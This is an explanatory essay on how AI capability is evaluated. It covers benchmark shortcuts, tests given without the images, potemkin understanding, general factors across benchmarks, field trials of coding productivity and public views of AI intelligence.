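*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max on altered versions of clinical cases. In 5 of 40 cases that tested whether the models recognised a contradiction, GPT-5 reversed a correct judgement that the other three kept. Each of the four models changed only about 5 percent of its judgements about which cases were urgent. So newer models can still be sensitive to the wording of a case, but how sensitive depends on the model and on what it has to judge.

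### Taking away what should be needed

Pfungst tested the horse Hans with questioners who didn't know the answers and found that Hans needed them to know. Researchers can also withhold something a system should need to answer a question, such as the picture the question is about, and see whether the system still answers correctly.

Gu and colleagues tested models on the same 175 questions without the pictures. Each question had five options, so guessing would score 20 percent, but GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 all scored about 37 percent. GPT-4o scored 3.4 percent because it usually refused to answer, which is arguably the best response when the picture is missing.

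To find out where the clue was, the researchers replaced the wrong options with answers from unrelated questions. When they replaced all four, GPT-5's score without the pictures fell to 20 percent, so the original options must have been helping it. They may have let the model recall a question it had seen in training, since many of the questions are online, or the right answer may have stood out among related diagnoses.

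*MIRAGE* (2026) found that four leading models kept on average 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on six widely used benchmarks when the images were removed. The models often described an image that was not there and reasoned from the description. The medical benchmarks were among the most susceptible to being answered without images.

The percentage of accuracy a model keeps without images somewhat overstates the problem, because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 80 percent on four-option questions with images and 56 percent without them. It has kept 70 percent of its accuracy, but random guessing would average 25 percent. Above that level, the model has kept 31 of 55 points, or about 56 percent.

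*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) included controls that received only the text of the questions. The best control scored 55.3 percent, while three models that also received the X-rays scored between 58.2 and 68.8 percent. In one group of questions, the X-ray always showed the abnormality being asked about. The same control answered yes to nearly every question about whether an abnormality was present, so it scored 91.8 percent on this group and beat one of the three models that received the X-rays.

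These results reveal a fault in the tests, but they do not show how a model answers when it has the picture. A model that can guess an answer from the wording may still use the image. To test this, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a wrong option correct, leaving the text unchanged. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent. They interpret the drop as a sign that models depend on learned pairings of images and answers, though they acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

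The same figures also show that GPT-5 was using the pictures. If it had ignored them, it would have repeated its earlier answers, and the 83.3 percent that had been right would have become wrong, leaving a score of at most 16.7 percent. It scored 51.7 percent, so it must have changed its answer to fit the new picture in at least 35 percent of cases.

Tests can also be designed so that pictures matter more. *MedRealMM* (2026) uses material from real online medical consultations in China, and patients' images raised leading models' scores by 14 to 20 points, in some cases nearly doubling them. In *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026), only the newest models judged the alignment of medical images well in most conditions, and none exceeded 75 percent when the images showed contours. This suggests that the newest models have gained some real visual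 ability, even though many popular benchmarks measure it poorly.

### Explaining a concept and using it

A teacher who hears a pupil correctly define a haiku as a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables usually assumes that the pupil could recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this is reasonable because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways and make consistent mistakes. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will define a haiku wrongly and write haiku with the same mistake, so a few questions are enough to find the error.

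Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. Let f*(x) be the correct verdict on an example x, and f(x) the verdict of someone with their own version of the concept. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every version f that people actually hold,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*.

The proof covers only the versions of the concept that people hold. A language model might misunderstand the concept in a way no person does, get every question in S right, and still be wrong elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake Potemkin villages.

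Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined these correctly 94.2 percent of the time. For each concept a model had defined correctly, the researchers then asked it to say whether an example fitted the concept, produce an example itself, and edit one so that it did or did not fit. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

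The published failure rates are 0.55 for classifying examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them. The researchers doubled the first figure so that guessing would have a failure rate of 1. The models actually got about 27 percent of the classification questions wrong, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The researchers also asked models to judge their own examples in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, and the newer o3-mini in fewer than 2 percent. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o in another test, where models wrote and answered questions related to ones they had got right, then marked their own answers. It was wrong about a third of the time, and GPT-4o about a quarter. The models all date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates may not apply to current systems.

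The study also did not measure how often people fail the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood a concept would not make such mistakes. That is believable for rhyme, but many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would struggle to write one in correct metre. Without results from people, it's hard to say how much of the 40 percent failure rate is specific to machines.

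### Borrowing controls from research on infants and animals

Mitchell argues that AI researchers should learn from psychologists who study infants and animals, who also have to find out what a mind can do without relying on self-reports. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched a wooden shape try to climb a hill. One puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down. Afterwards, the babies almost always reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that they preferred helpful behaviour.

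In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top. They repeated the experiment, varying which scenes included the bouncing, and the babies chose whichever puppet appeared in the scene with the bouncing. When the climber bounced in both scenes, the babies chose each puppet about half the time. The first group replied in 2015 that the new scenes had made the climber's goal harder to see. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

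Mitchell thinks AI research has too little of this back-and-forth. In her six principles, she asks researchers to watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in machines, test rival explanations, and vary the questions. She also asks them to investigate how a system gets its answers, distinguish a lack of ability from an inability to show it, and study errors and publish negative results. In August 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she still thought researchers lacked adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

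The dispute about babies took 17 years, but companies now replace their models within months, so a finding about one model may be out of date before anyone has repeated it. Researchers can still reuse a good control on later models. For example, anyone with a new medical benchmark can remove the images and run the questions through the latest model. Mitchell's advice is most practical when it leads to routine checks like this.

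### People's shortcuts and the format of the test

People use shortcuts too. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment with the sentence "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic." Some readers thought that Jerry had played the violin, although the violin was gathering dust. People taking multiple-choice exams, including medical students, also learn to eliminate unlikely options. It would be unfair to deny that a model understands medicine just because it does the same.

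However, people who use a shortcut can usually also solve the problem without it. Linguists who had never seen HANS got 97 percent of its questions right, and the online workers' errors did not follow the overlap rule. People and models are best compared on questions where the shortcut fails.

A failure can also come from the format of the test. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how well someone shows it on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises psychologist Chaz Firestone's 2020 argument that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she does not understand the wording. Researchers may also give people instructions and practice questions that they do not give a model. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*,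 imagines giving a written intelligence test to a dog, which would score zero because it cannot read.

Mitchell describes a 2024 study by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank in which small language models did badly when asked whether sentences were grammatical. But the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences showed that they could tell good grammar from bad.

According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), researchers who study language models use the distinction between performance and competence almost exclusively to discount successes, whereas psychologists also use it to excuse failures. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) apply it to both successes and failures in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They find that accuracy on abstract puzzles overstates models' ability when the puzzles are text and understates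 it when they are images.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns *The Illusion of Thinking*, which researchers at Apple published in June 2025. They tested models that write out long chains of reasoning on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. The researchers concluded that the models had not learned to reason in a general way.

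Critics, including Alex Lawsen, replied that the models' failures reflected limits on how much they could write rather than on how well they could reason. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen, and the models had to write out every one. When Lawsen instead asked models for a short program that would print the moves, they could write it. He also pointed out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

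The last objection is decisive for those puzzles, since a model shouldn't lose marks for failing to solve the impossible. The objection about length explains less, because the Apple researchers also found that models wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, although they had room for more, and that telling them the method did not prevent the collapse. A model that can write the program evidently has the right method, but carrying it out for a thousand steps without a mistake is a different ability, which people would also find hard without pen and paper.

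### Unfamiliar methods

A model's method can be unlike a person's and still be intelligent. Mitchell calls Hans a genius at reading faces, which is a more useful skill for a horse than arithmetic. Hans's method failed as arithmetic because it depended on someone who already knew the answer. Similarly, the overlap rule is bad because it gives the wrong answer when the actor and the judge change places, and it would be just as bad if people used it.

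A strange method that still works after every such change is much harder to dismiss. Block would still dismiss it if it turned out to be his lookup table, because he thought intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers. Someone who only wants to know whether a machine can add has no reason to object to a method that always gives the right sum. But researchers can try only some of the possible changes, so even that person has a reason to ask how the method works, because the answer may reveal where it will fail.

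## What a score predicts about other tests and about real work

A numeracy test can help an employer choose between applicants because people who do well on one mental test tend to do fairly well on others, and long experience has linked test scores to later results at school and work. AI researchers borrowed such tests without having a similar record for AI systems. They now have enough scores to estimate how well one benchmark predicts another, but much less evidence on whether a high score predicts useful work.

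### How psychologists find a common factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores are related, with 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one. In people, the average correlation across a wide range of tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to research cited in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024). At a correlation of 0.5, people who score 20 points above average on one test will score about 10 points above average on another with the same spread of scores.

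Spearman explained the pattern with a general factor, g, which affects every test to some degree. The invented scores below show how to find such a factor.

| Person | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Ben | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Cara | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Dev | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Eva | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The average on each test is 6. To correlate vocabulary with arithmetic, we multiply each person's difference from 6 on one test by their difference on the other, and add the results: (2 × 1) + (1 × 2) + (0 × 0) + (−1 × −2) + (−2 × −1) = 8. Dividing by 10, the sum of the squared differences on either test, gives a correlation of 0.8. Puzzles correlate at 0.6 with each of the other two tests.

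Now suppose that each score is the common factor multiplied by a fixed weight, the loading, plus something peculiar to that test. With all the variables on the same scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. The three correlations therefore determine the loadings:

(vocabulary loading)² = (0.8 × 0.6) / 0.6 = 0.8

A test's squared loading is the share of its variation that the factor accounts for. Here it is 80 percent each for vocabulary and arithmetic and 45 percent for puzzles, an average of about 68 percent.

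Three tests are too few to check the theory, because a single factor fits almost any three positive correlations. With a fourth test, we can check it. If that test correlated 0.7 with vocabulary, the loadings imply that it should also correlate 0.7 with arithmetic and about 0.53 with puzzles. A much higher correlation with puzzles would mean that the fourth test and the puzzle test share something besides the common factor.

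The general factor, g, usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation between people's scores on a set of tests. It summarises the correlations between tests but does not explain them, and psychologists still disagree about whether g is one capacity or the result of many abilities that develop together.

### The general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac applied the same method to language models. In March 2024, they took scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of the 3,862 models were slight variations on one another, so they kept 591. They used 12 tests, including GSM8k and groups of MMLU questions on subjects such as law, health and history.

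Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation, considerably more than in people. The researchers found only one other factor, which combined specialist knowledge with reading. They had expected four narrower abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence (reasoning with unfamiliar problems, mathematical knowledge, specialist knowledge, and reading and writing), but that model did not fit.

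Some of the difference between models and people comes from how they are tested. Models do not get tired, so researchers can give them very long tests, whose scores contain less random error. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a good intelligence test for people, since all of them used text and none tested spatial ability. The 591 models probably still included many that developers had made by retraining or merging others, so they are not independent in the way 591 people would be.

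For these reasons, Ilić and Gignac avoid calling their factor artificial general intelligence. They leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement, by which they mean skill acquired through training on similar material.

### One scale for many benchmarks

If a single dimension accounts for most of the differences between models, it makes sense to combine many benchmarks into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind funded and helped write the paper, but Epoch runs the index independently.

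A simple average of benchmark scores would be unfair, because developers test their models on different benchmarks. Suppose one model scores 70 percent on an easy benchmark and another scores 40 percent on a hard one. If other models have taken both, their results show how much harder the second benchmark is, which makes it possible to compare the first two models. Examiners use the same approach, item response theory, to compare students who sat different exams.

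As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the index gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. It then finds the values that best fit all the known scores, using the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

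The numbers on the scale are a convention. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so 20 points is the difference between those two models. In September 2026 Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167, 17 points above GPT-5. The size of each step depends on the formula and on which benchmarks people have chosen to build, so these scores don't show that Astra is 11 percent more intelligent than GPT-5, or that the 17 points represent nearly as large a gain in ability as the earlier 20.

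The method assumes a single dimension. If benchmarks had little in common, the index would predict individual scores badly, but Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that it predicts them very well. In a separate analysis, Epoch calculated the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captured the most variation between models. It captured about half, and all the weights were positive. Epoch had to fill gaps in the data with estimates based on similar models, which may have made the common pattern look somewhat stronger.

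### Whether a reasoning test measures reasoning

A general factor makes it harder to tell whether a benchmark measures the specific ability it is named after. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two checks, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) illustrates with mathematics. The first, convergent validity, means that if the benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the other. The second, discriminant validity, means that the two should agree more closely with each other than either does with a geography quiz. Without discriminant validity, the scores may still measure mathematics, but they give no evidence of a mathematical ability separate from being good at benchmarks.

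Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran both checks on 56 benchmarks with 53 models. Seventeen of the benchmarks were presented as measuring capabilities such as reasoning or knowledge, and the other 39 concerned safety, including bias and refusing harmful requests. The researchers left out four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four on which the answer format had distorted the rankings, then compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models.

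Two reasoning benchmarks usually ranked the models in much the same order, but so did a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. The scores therefore mostly failed to distinguish one capability from another. The only exception was summarisation, where the models ranked differently than they did on the other benchmarks.

The researchers also hid a fifth of the individual answers to each pair of benchmarks and tried to predict them from the rest. They first gave each model one ability score for both benchmarks, then a separate score for each. On a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1, the second score improved predictions by an average of 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. Two tests of reasoning were therefore, if anything, slightly less alike than a test of reasoning and a test of knowledge.

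The same method can find a real difference. Some benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it refuses harmless ones. A model that refuses a lot does well on the first kind and badly on the second. Using separate abilities improved the predictions for these benchmarks by 0.062.

Benchmarks also agreed more when they were scored the same way, whether by multiple choice, exact match or a language model acting as judge. Sharing a scoring method predicted agreement about twice as strongly as being designed to measure the same concept. A model may therefore score well on tests of two different abilities because the same kind of judge rates its answers highly.

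The BBQ benchmark appears to be mislabeled as a test of social bias. Its accuracy scores correlate more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. A company could therefore improve its score by making the model better at logic, yet companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only result on bias when they release a new model.

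Someone has to read the questions to find out why a benchmark behaves like this. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that researchers should publish every question and answer along with the total scores. The paper presents a collection of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to show that this is practical.

None of this proves that models lack a distinct ability to reason. Desai and colleagues did not remove the general factor before comparing benchmarks, so they could have missed a smaller, more specific ability. People's scores on mathematical and verbal tests also correlate, and psychologists have needed large and varied sets of tests to separate the two abilities. But a company that announces a gain in "reasoning" based on such a benchmark usually has no evidence that the model improved at reasoning rather than at tests in general.

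### What the common factor may be

Shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged five to fifteen because older children have larger feet and know more words. Most of the correlation disappears among children of the same age. A general factor across AI models could arise in a similar way, without a single capacity behind the correlated scores.

A model's size, meaning its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), is one possible counterpart of age. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size had a correlation of 0.54 with the general factor. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. Kearns examined 19 tasks from another Hugging Face leaderboard and found an average correlation of 0.64 between them. Subtracting the score expected from each model's size lowered the average to 0.48. Size accounted for some of the correlation,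 but models of equal size still tended to be good or bad at many tasks at once.

Kearns goes further and treats the dominant factor as largely a stand-in for model size. In a standard analysis of his data, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the shared variation. He then used a statistical model in which size influences several abilities and scores follow an S-shaped curve as ability increases. This produced three factors, which accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. However, a version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split of 41, 37 and 14 percent. The curve therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, so his result is weaker evidence about size than it first appears.

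The number of factors depends on other choices too. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one study found three factors in language models while Ilić found only one. It suggests that such an analysis can be trusted only if the tests cover most of the relevant abilities, and that AI systems may need different tests from people, just as children need different tests from adults.

Companies seldom publish the size of their best models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead. He took scores on 12 benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of 6 July 2026. The data covered 421 configurations, each a model at a particular setting, but the main results come from the 96 that had a score on every benchmark. The first factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the shared variation, and newer models scored higher on it. When Zhu removed the part of each score that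 followed the release date, the first factor's share fell to 59.6 percent. The 95 percent interval for the change was wide, from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5.

Removing the effect of release date also removes real progress, since newer models may score higher because they are more capable. Zhu's analysis is most useful for choosing among models released at about the same time. Much of the difference between models on a leaderboard reflects their age, which matters little for that choice.

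Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks that need several steps and tools. One of them, GDPval, consists of tasks from professional jobs. Zhu tested in two ways whether these "economic" benchmarks measure anything that a general score misses, and the results conflicted. The benchmarks did not form a factor of their own by the rule he had fixed beforehand. But when he predicted a model's score on each of them from its other scores, three factors did slightly better than a single average, accounting for 80.8 percent of the variation instead of 77.1. The gain was just as large for the ordinary academic benchmarks, and it reversed when he used a different type of prediction method. So a single average predicts most of the variation in models' scores on these benchmarks, and what it misses isn't specific to paid work.

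Scores on different benchmarks may also correlate because developers train on much the same web text and want high scores on many of the same benchmarks. Epoch's article on "Claudiness" describes a "deep" world in which a single ability governs performance on many apparently unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. It contrasts this with a "contingent" world, where the abilities are separate but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

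The difference would appear on tasks that developers had ignored. A company might improve its model's law, biology and programming through three unrelated projects, raising all three scores from 40 to 80. The scores would then be perfectly correlated across the company's old and new models. The model's ability to plan a railway timetable would also improve in the deep world, but not in the contingent one.

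The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised programs at a wide range of language tasks. Epoch's second, much weaker dimension supports the contingent view a little. Claude models scored high on it because they were good at tasks that involve acting on a computer but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, which matches what Anthropic was thought to be concentrating on. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, training on Arena data doubled one score and barely changed others, which also supports this view, although the model was small.

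Epoch suggests testing models on unusual tasks to see whether the general factor predicts their scores. But outsiders cannot easily tell which tasks are unusual for a model, because they do not know what was in its training data.

### Why a test that works for people may not work for machines

Even a deep general factor would not make a human exam valid for machines. A medical licensing exam doesn't test whether candidates can remember what a patient said ten minutes earlier, because any person able to pass can do that. The exam measures medical knowledge, and the examiners rely on the other abilities that accompany it in people. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, has argued that academic tests predict practical success only because the two go together in people, and that nobody can assume the same of AI systems.

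A strong correlation across models does not settle this, because correlations do not depend on the overall level of the scores. If every puzzle score in the invented table drops by 3 points, Cara has 1 out of 10 and the whole group is bad at puzzles, but each correlation stays the same. Similarly, the best model on one benchmark can be the best on nearly all of them while every model fails at something that most people find easy. The general factor helps to predict which of two models will do better on a new test, but not whether either will do as well as a person with the same exam result.

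Researchers would need both benchmark scores and results from real jobs for many models to find out what a score predicts about work. Psychologists have test scores and job results for a great many people. Most field studies of AI cover one or two models, so they can show how useful those models were in a particular setting but not how usefulness changes with the score.

### Programmers at work

Software is the best place to look for the "benchmark-reality gap", a term from Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, because models score well on programming benchmarks and programmers use the models every day. In the first half of 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes METR's summary. The developers completed 246 tasks on established software projects, on which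 they had worked for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took developers 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent interval, 2 to 39 percent). Both the developers and outside experts had greatly overestimated how much AI would speed up the work. Like a benchmark score, a favourable impression of a tool is therefore poor evidence that it saves time.

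The trial did not measure what a model can do alone. People who know a project well may need little help with it, yet they still spend time writing requests and checking the answers. A model that is good at fixing bugs could therefore slow down someone who would have fixed them faster alone. The models tested are also old now, so the result does not apply to current ones.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial finished tasks about 18 percent faster with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent faster, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown. In February 2026, METR announced that the data were unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if it meant working without AI (METR, 2026). Between 30 and 50 percent of participants also said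 they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI.

For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI halves the time for five and makes no difference to the others, so it saves 25 percent overall. If the developer withholds the five that AI speeds up because doing them without it would be tedious, the study will show no time saved. METR therefore thinks its estimates of the time saved are probably too low. The refusals suggest that developers had come to value the tools highly, although the first trial showed that developers can be wrong about how much time AI saves.

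Even where AI speeds up coding, the output of finished software may not increase as much. For example, if a group of programmers with AI did 2.8 times as much coding as before but put out only 1.3 times as many releases, they would be doing more than twice as much coding for each release.

The extra code might be of little value, or the releases might be larger. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the code and persuade people to use it, and faster coding does not remove those steps. The amount of code is therefore another proxy, and a company that judged AI by counting its programmers' code changes could considerably overestimate the benefit.

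### Solving problems that nobody had solved

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence in the other direction. A model cannot have memorised the solution to an open problem, and a correct proof is valuable in itself rather than as a sign of some other ability.

Someone still has to check that the proof is correct. If it is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, anyone can run the check without relying on the company that built the model. But a mathematician has to confirm that the formal statement means what the company says it does. A proof that only the company has examined is best treated as unconfirmed.

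Even a list of correct proofs would not show a model's success rate, because a company can try the model on as many open problems as it likes and publish only the ones it solves. Publishing 700 proofs would mean a 70% success rate if the model had tried 1,000 problems, but 0.7% if it had tried 100,000.

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems already had known answers. Sina credits it with solving two of the 68 open Erdős problems in Epoch's set, or about 3 percent. The Tier 4 score was therefore a poor guide to the model's performance on open problems. However, the mathematicians who had tried those 68 problems had solved none of them, so 3 percent is remarkable by human standards.

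## Why a high-scoring system can seem unintelligent

Few people who use AI at work read benchmark questions. They judge a system by how it handles their own requests, and some are unimpressed by models with excellent scores. The fault may lie in the system or in their expectations. This reaction may also be less common than the complaints suggest, since survey results are mixed.

### Whether people find current systems intelligent

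In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 American adults whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. 33 percent said better, 29 percent said worse and 25 percent said about the same. The margin of error was about 4 points, so neither side clearly leads. More respondents rated AI better than people at factual questions than rated it worse (44 percent to 18). They were about evenly split on complex reasoning (33 to 28), and more rated AI worse at creativity than better (37 to 25).

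Frequent AI users were more likely than people who rarely or never used it to rate it above humans on all three. So the unfavourable view does not come mainly from experience, although people who think well of AI may also choose to use it more. The answers also partly reflect what respondents think of other people. AI led the average person by 4 points but the average Democrat by 13 and the average Republican by 15, because supporters of each party thought poorly of the other party's supporters.

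Users can also call a system smart without believing that it thinks. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models* (2025) reports a survey of 500 American users. Forty-nine percent thought the model they used was smarter than they were, but only 39 percent said it showed a capacity to think and reason at least some of the time. So at least 10 percent called it smarter than themselves without saying that it could reason.

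Researchers were more sceptical. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29 percent agreed that current systems were intelligent, and more respondents attributed intelligence to ants. About 77 percent of senior researchers disagreed that current systems were intelligent, while about 56 percent of students agreed. Respondents who wanted to build intelligent systems were more likely to think current systems were intelligent.

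Most respondents expected an intelligent system to generalise, adapt and reason, and between 54 and 59 percent ticked each of these abilities as lacking. An unticked box doesn't necessarily mean that the respondent thought the ability was present, since only 53 percent ticked embodiment as lacking even though ChatGPT has no body. The respondents were also volunteers judging models that are now old.

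By contrast, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in a Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They compare the evidence for intelligence in AI with the evidence we accept for people. According to Johnson of UC San Diego, they think leading models already meet two levels of evidence, adequate conversation and expert problem solving, and that few humans would meet the third, revolutionary scientific discovery.

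### The AI effect

One explanation is that people raise the standard for intelligence whenever machines meet it. The historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's successes, leaving AI researchers with only the problems they have not solved. Douglas Hofstadter popularised a saying he credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler later said his actual words were that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Hofstadter's version is about which programs people call AI, and a company may drop that label simply because a product has become ordinary. Tesler's version is the stronger claim that people change what they mean by intelligence.

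According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Hofstadter has argued that people change the definition to preserve what is distinctive about humanity. A friend of the essay's author suggests that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, or even superhuman.

The psychologists Santoro and Monin tested a version of this idea in *The AI Effect* (2023), across five studies with 5,111 participants. They first sorted 20 human attributes into those that people think AI shares, such as using logic or language, and those that people think only humans have, such as personality or beliefs. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people in the main experiment read an article about either AI or trees, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively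 human attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiment is good evidence that reading about AI caused the difference. But they rated what is essential to being human, not what counts as intelligence. Someone can decide that morality matters more than logic in a person and still consider a chess program intelligent. The experiment also measured opinions just after people had read one article, and Santoro and Monin leave open whether people will get used to advances in AI and stop reacting this way.

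A changed standard is not necessarily a bias, as the case of Deep Blue showed. Many complaints also don't depend on redefining intelligence, because they are about things that machines still get wrong. An office worker told the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun in 2026 that AI seemed to organise material well, but that its results kept including false statements, which often took time to check.

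### Expectations borrowed from people

Someone who sees a colleague solve a difficult equation will assume that she can also work out a restaurant bill. In *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?*, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make such inferences about language models. They showed participants a question that a person or a model had answered correctly or incorrectly, and asked whether the same person or model would get another question right. They collected about 19,000 of these judgements across 79 tasks from MMLU and a second large benchmark, BIG-bench.

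Participants predicted people's answers fairly well but models' answers much less well. Their judgements still followed a pattern, which the researchers call the human generalisation function, and a program could learn to predict it. The researchers then examined which questions people would give each model based on these beliefs. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on those questions than smaller ones.

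In a hypothetical example, people trust a weak model with only the 40 questions out of 100 that they expect it to answer correctly, and it gets 38 right. They trust a strong model with all 100, and it gets 85 right. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses ten, the weak model scores 38 − 20 = 18 and the strong one scores 85 − 150 = −65. A benchmark would rank the strong model first, but its users have more reason to feel let down.

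The economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found a more specific version of the mistake in *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024). Their participants expected AI to find the same mathematics questions hard or easy as people do, so when it failed an easy question, they doubted it could answer harder ones. But the AI's success on the study's questions was unrelated to how hard people found them. The study supports the main finding of Vafa and his colleagues with a different design, although newer models may be easier to predict.

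An observer who assumes that models make easy mistakes as rarely as people do will condemn a model too quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a competent person gets an easy question wrong 1 percent of the time and an incompetent person 30 percent of the time. An observer who starts with even odds and sees one mistake should now put the odds that the person is incompetent at 30 to 1, or about 97 percent. Now suppose a capable model gets the question wrong 10 percent of the time and a poor model 30 percent. After one mistake, the odds that the model is poor are only 3 to 1, or 75 percent. Still, a 10 percent error rate on easy questions is a real weakness, and a user who needs those questions answered reliably is right to complain.

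### The jagged profile

A system has a jagged profile if it excels at hard tasks but fails at some that people find easy. Mitchell writes in her Yale Review essay that one skill often predicts similar skills in a person but not in current AI. For example, a system may summarise a real book accurately and then summarise a book that does not exist in the same confident tone. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, similarly complained in February 2026 that current systems could win gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad and still make mistakes in elementary mathematics.

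In the same month, a company called The Focus AI asked 131 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but only 31 models gave it, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun. Walking would be good advice for almost any other errand of 50 metres, so a model can fail by following what people usually write about short distances.

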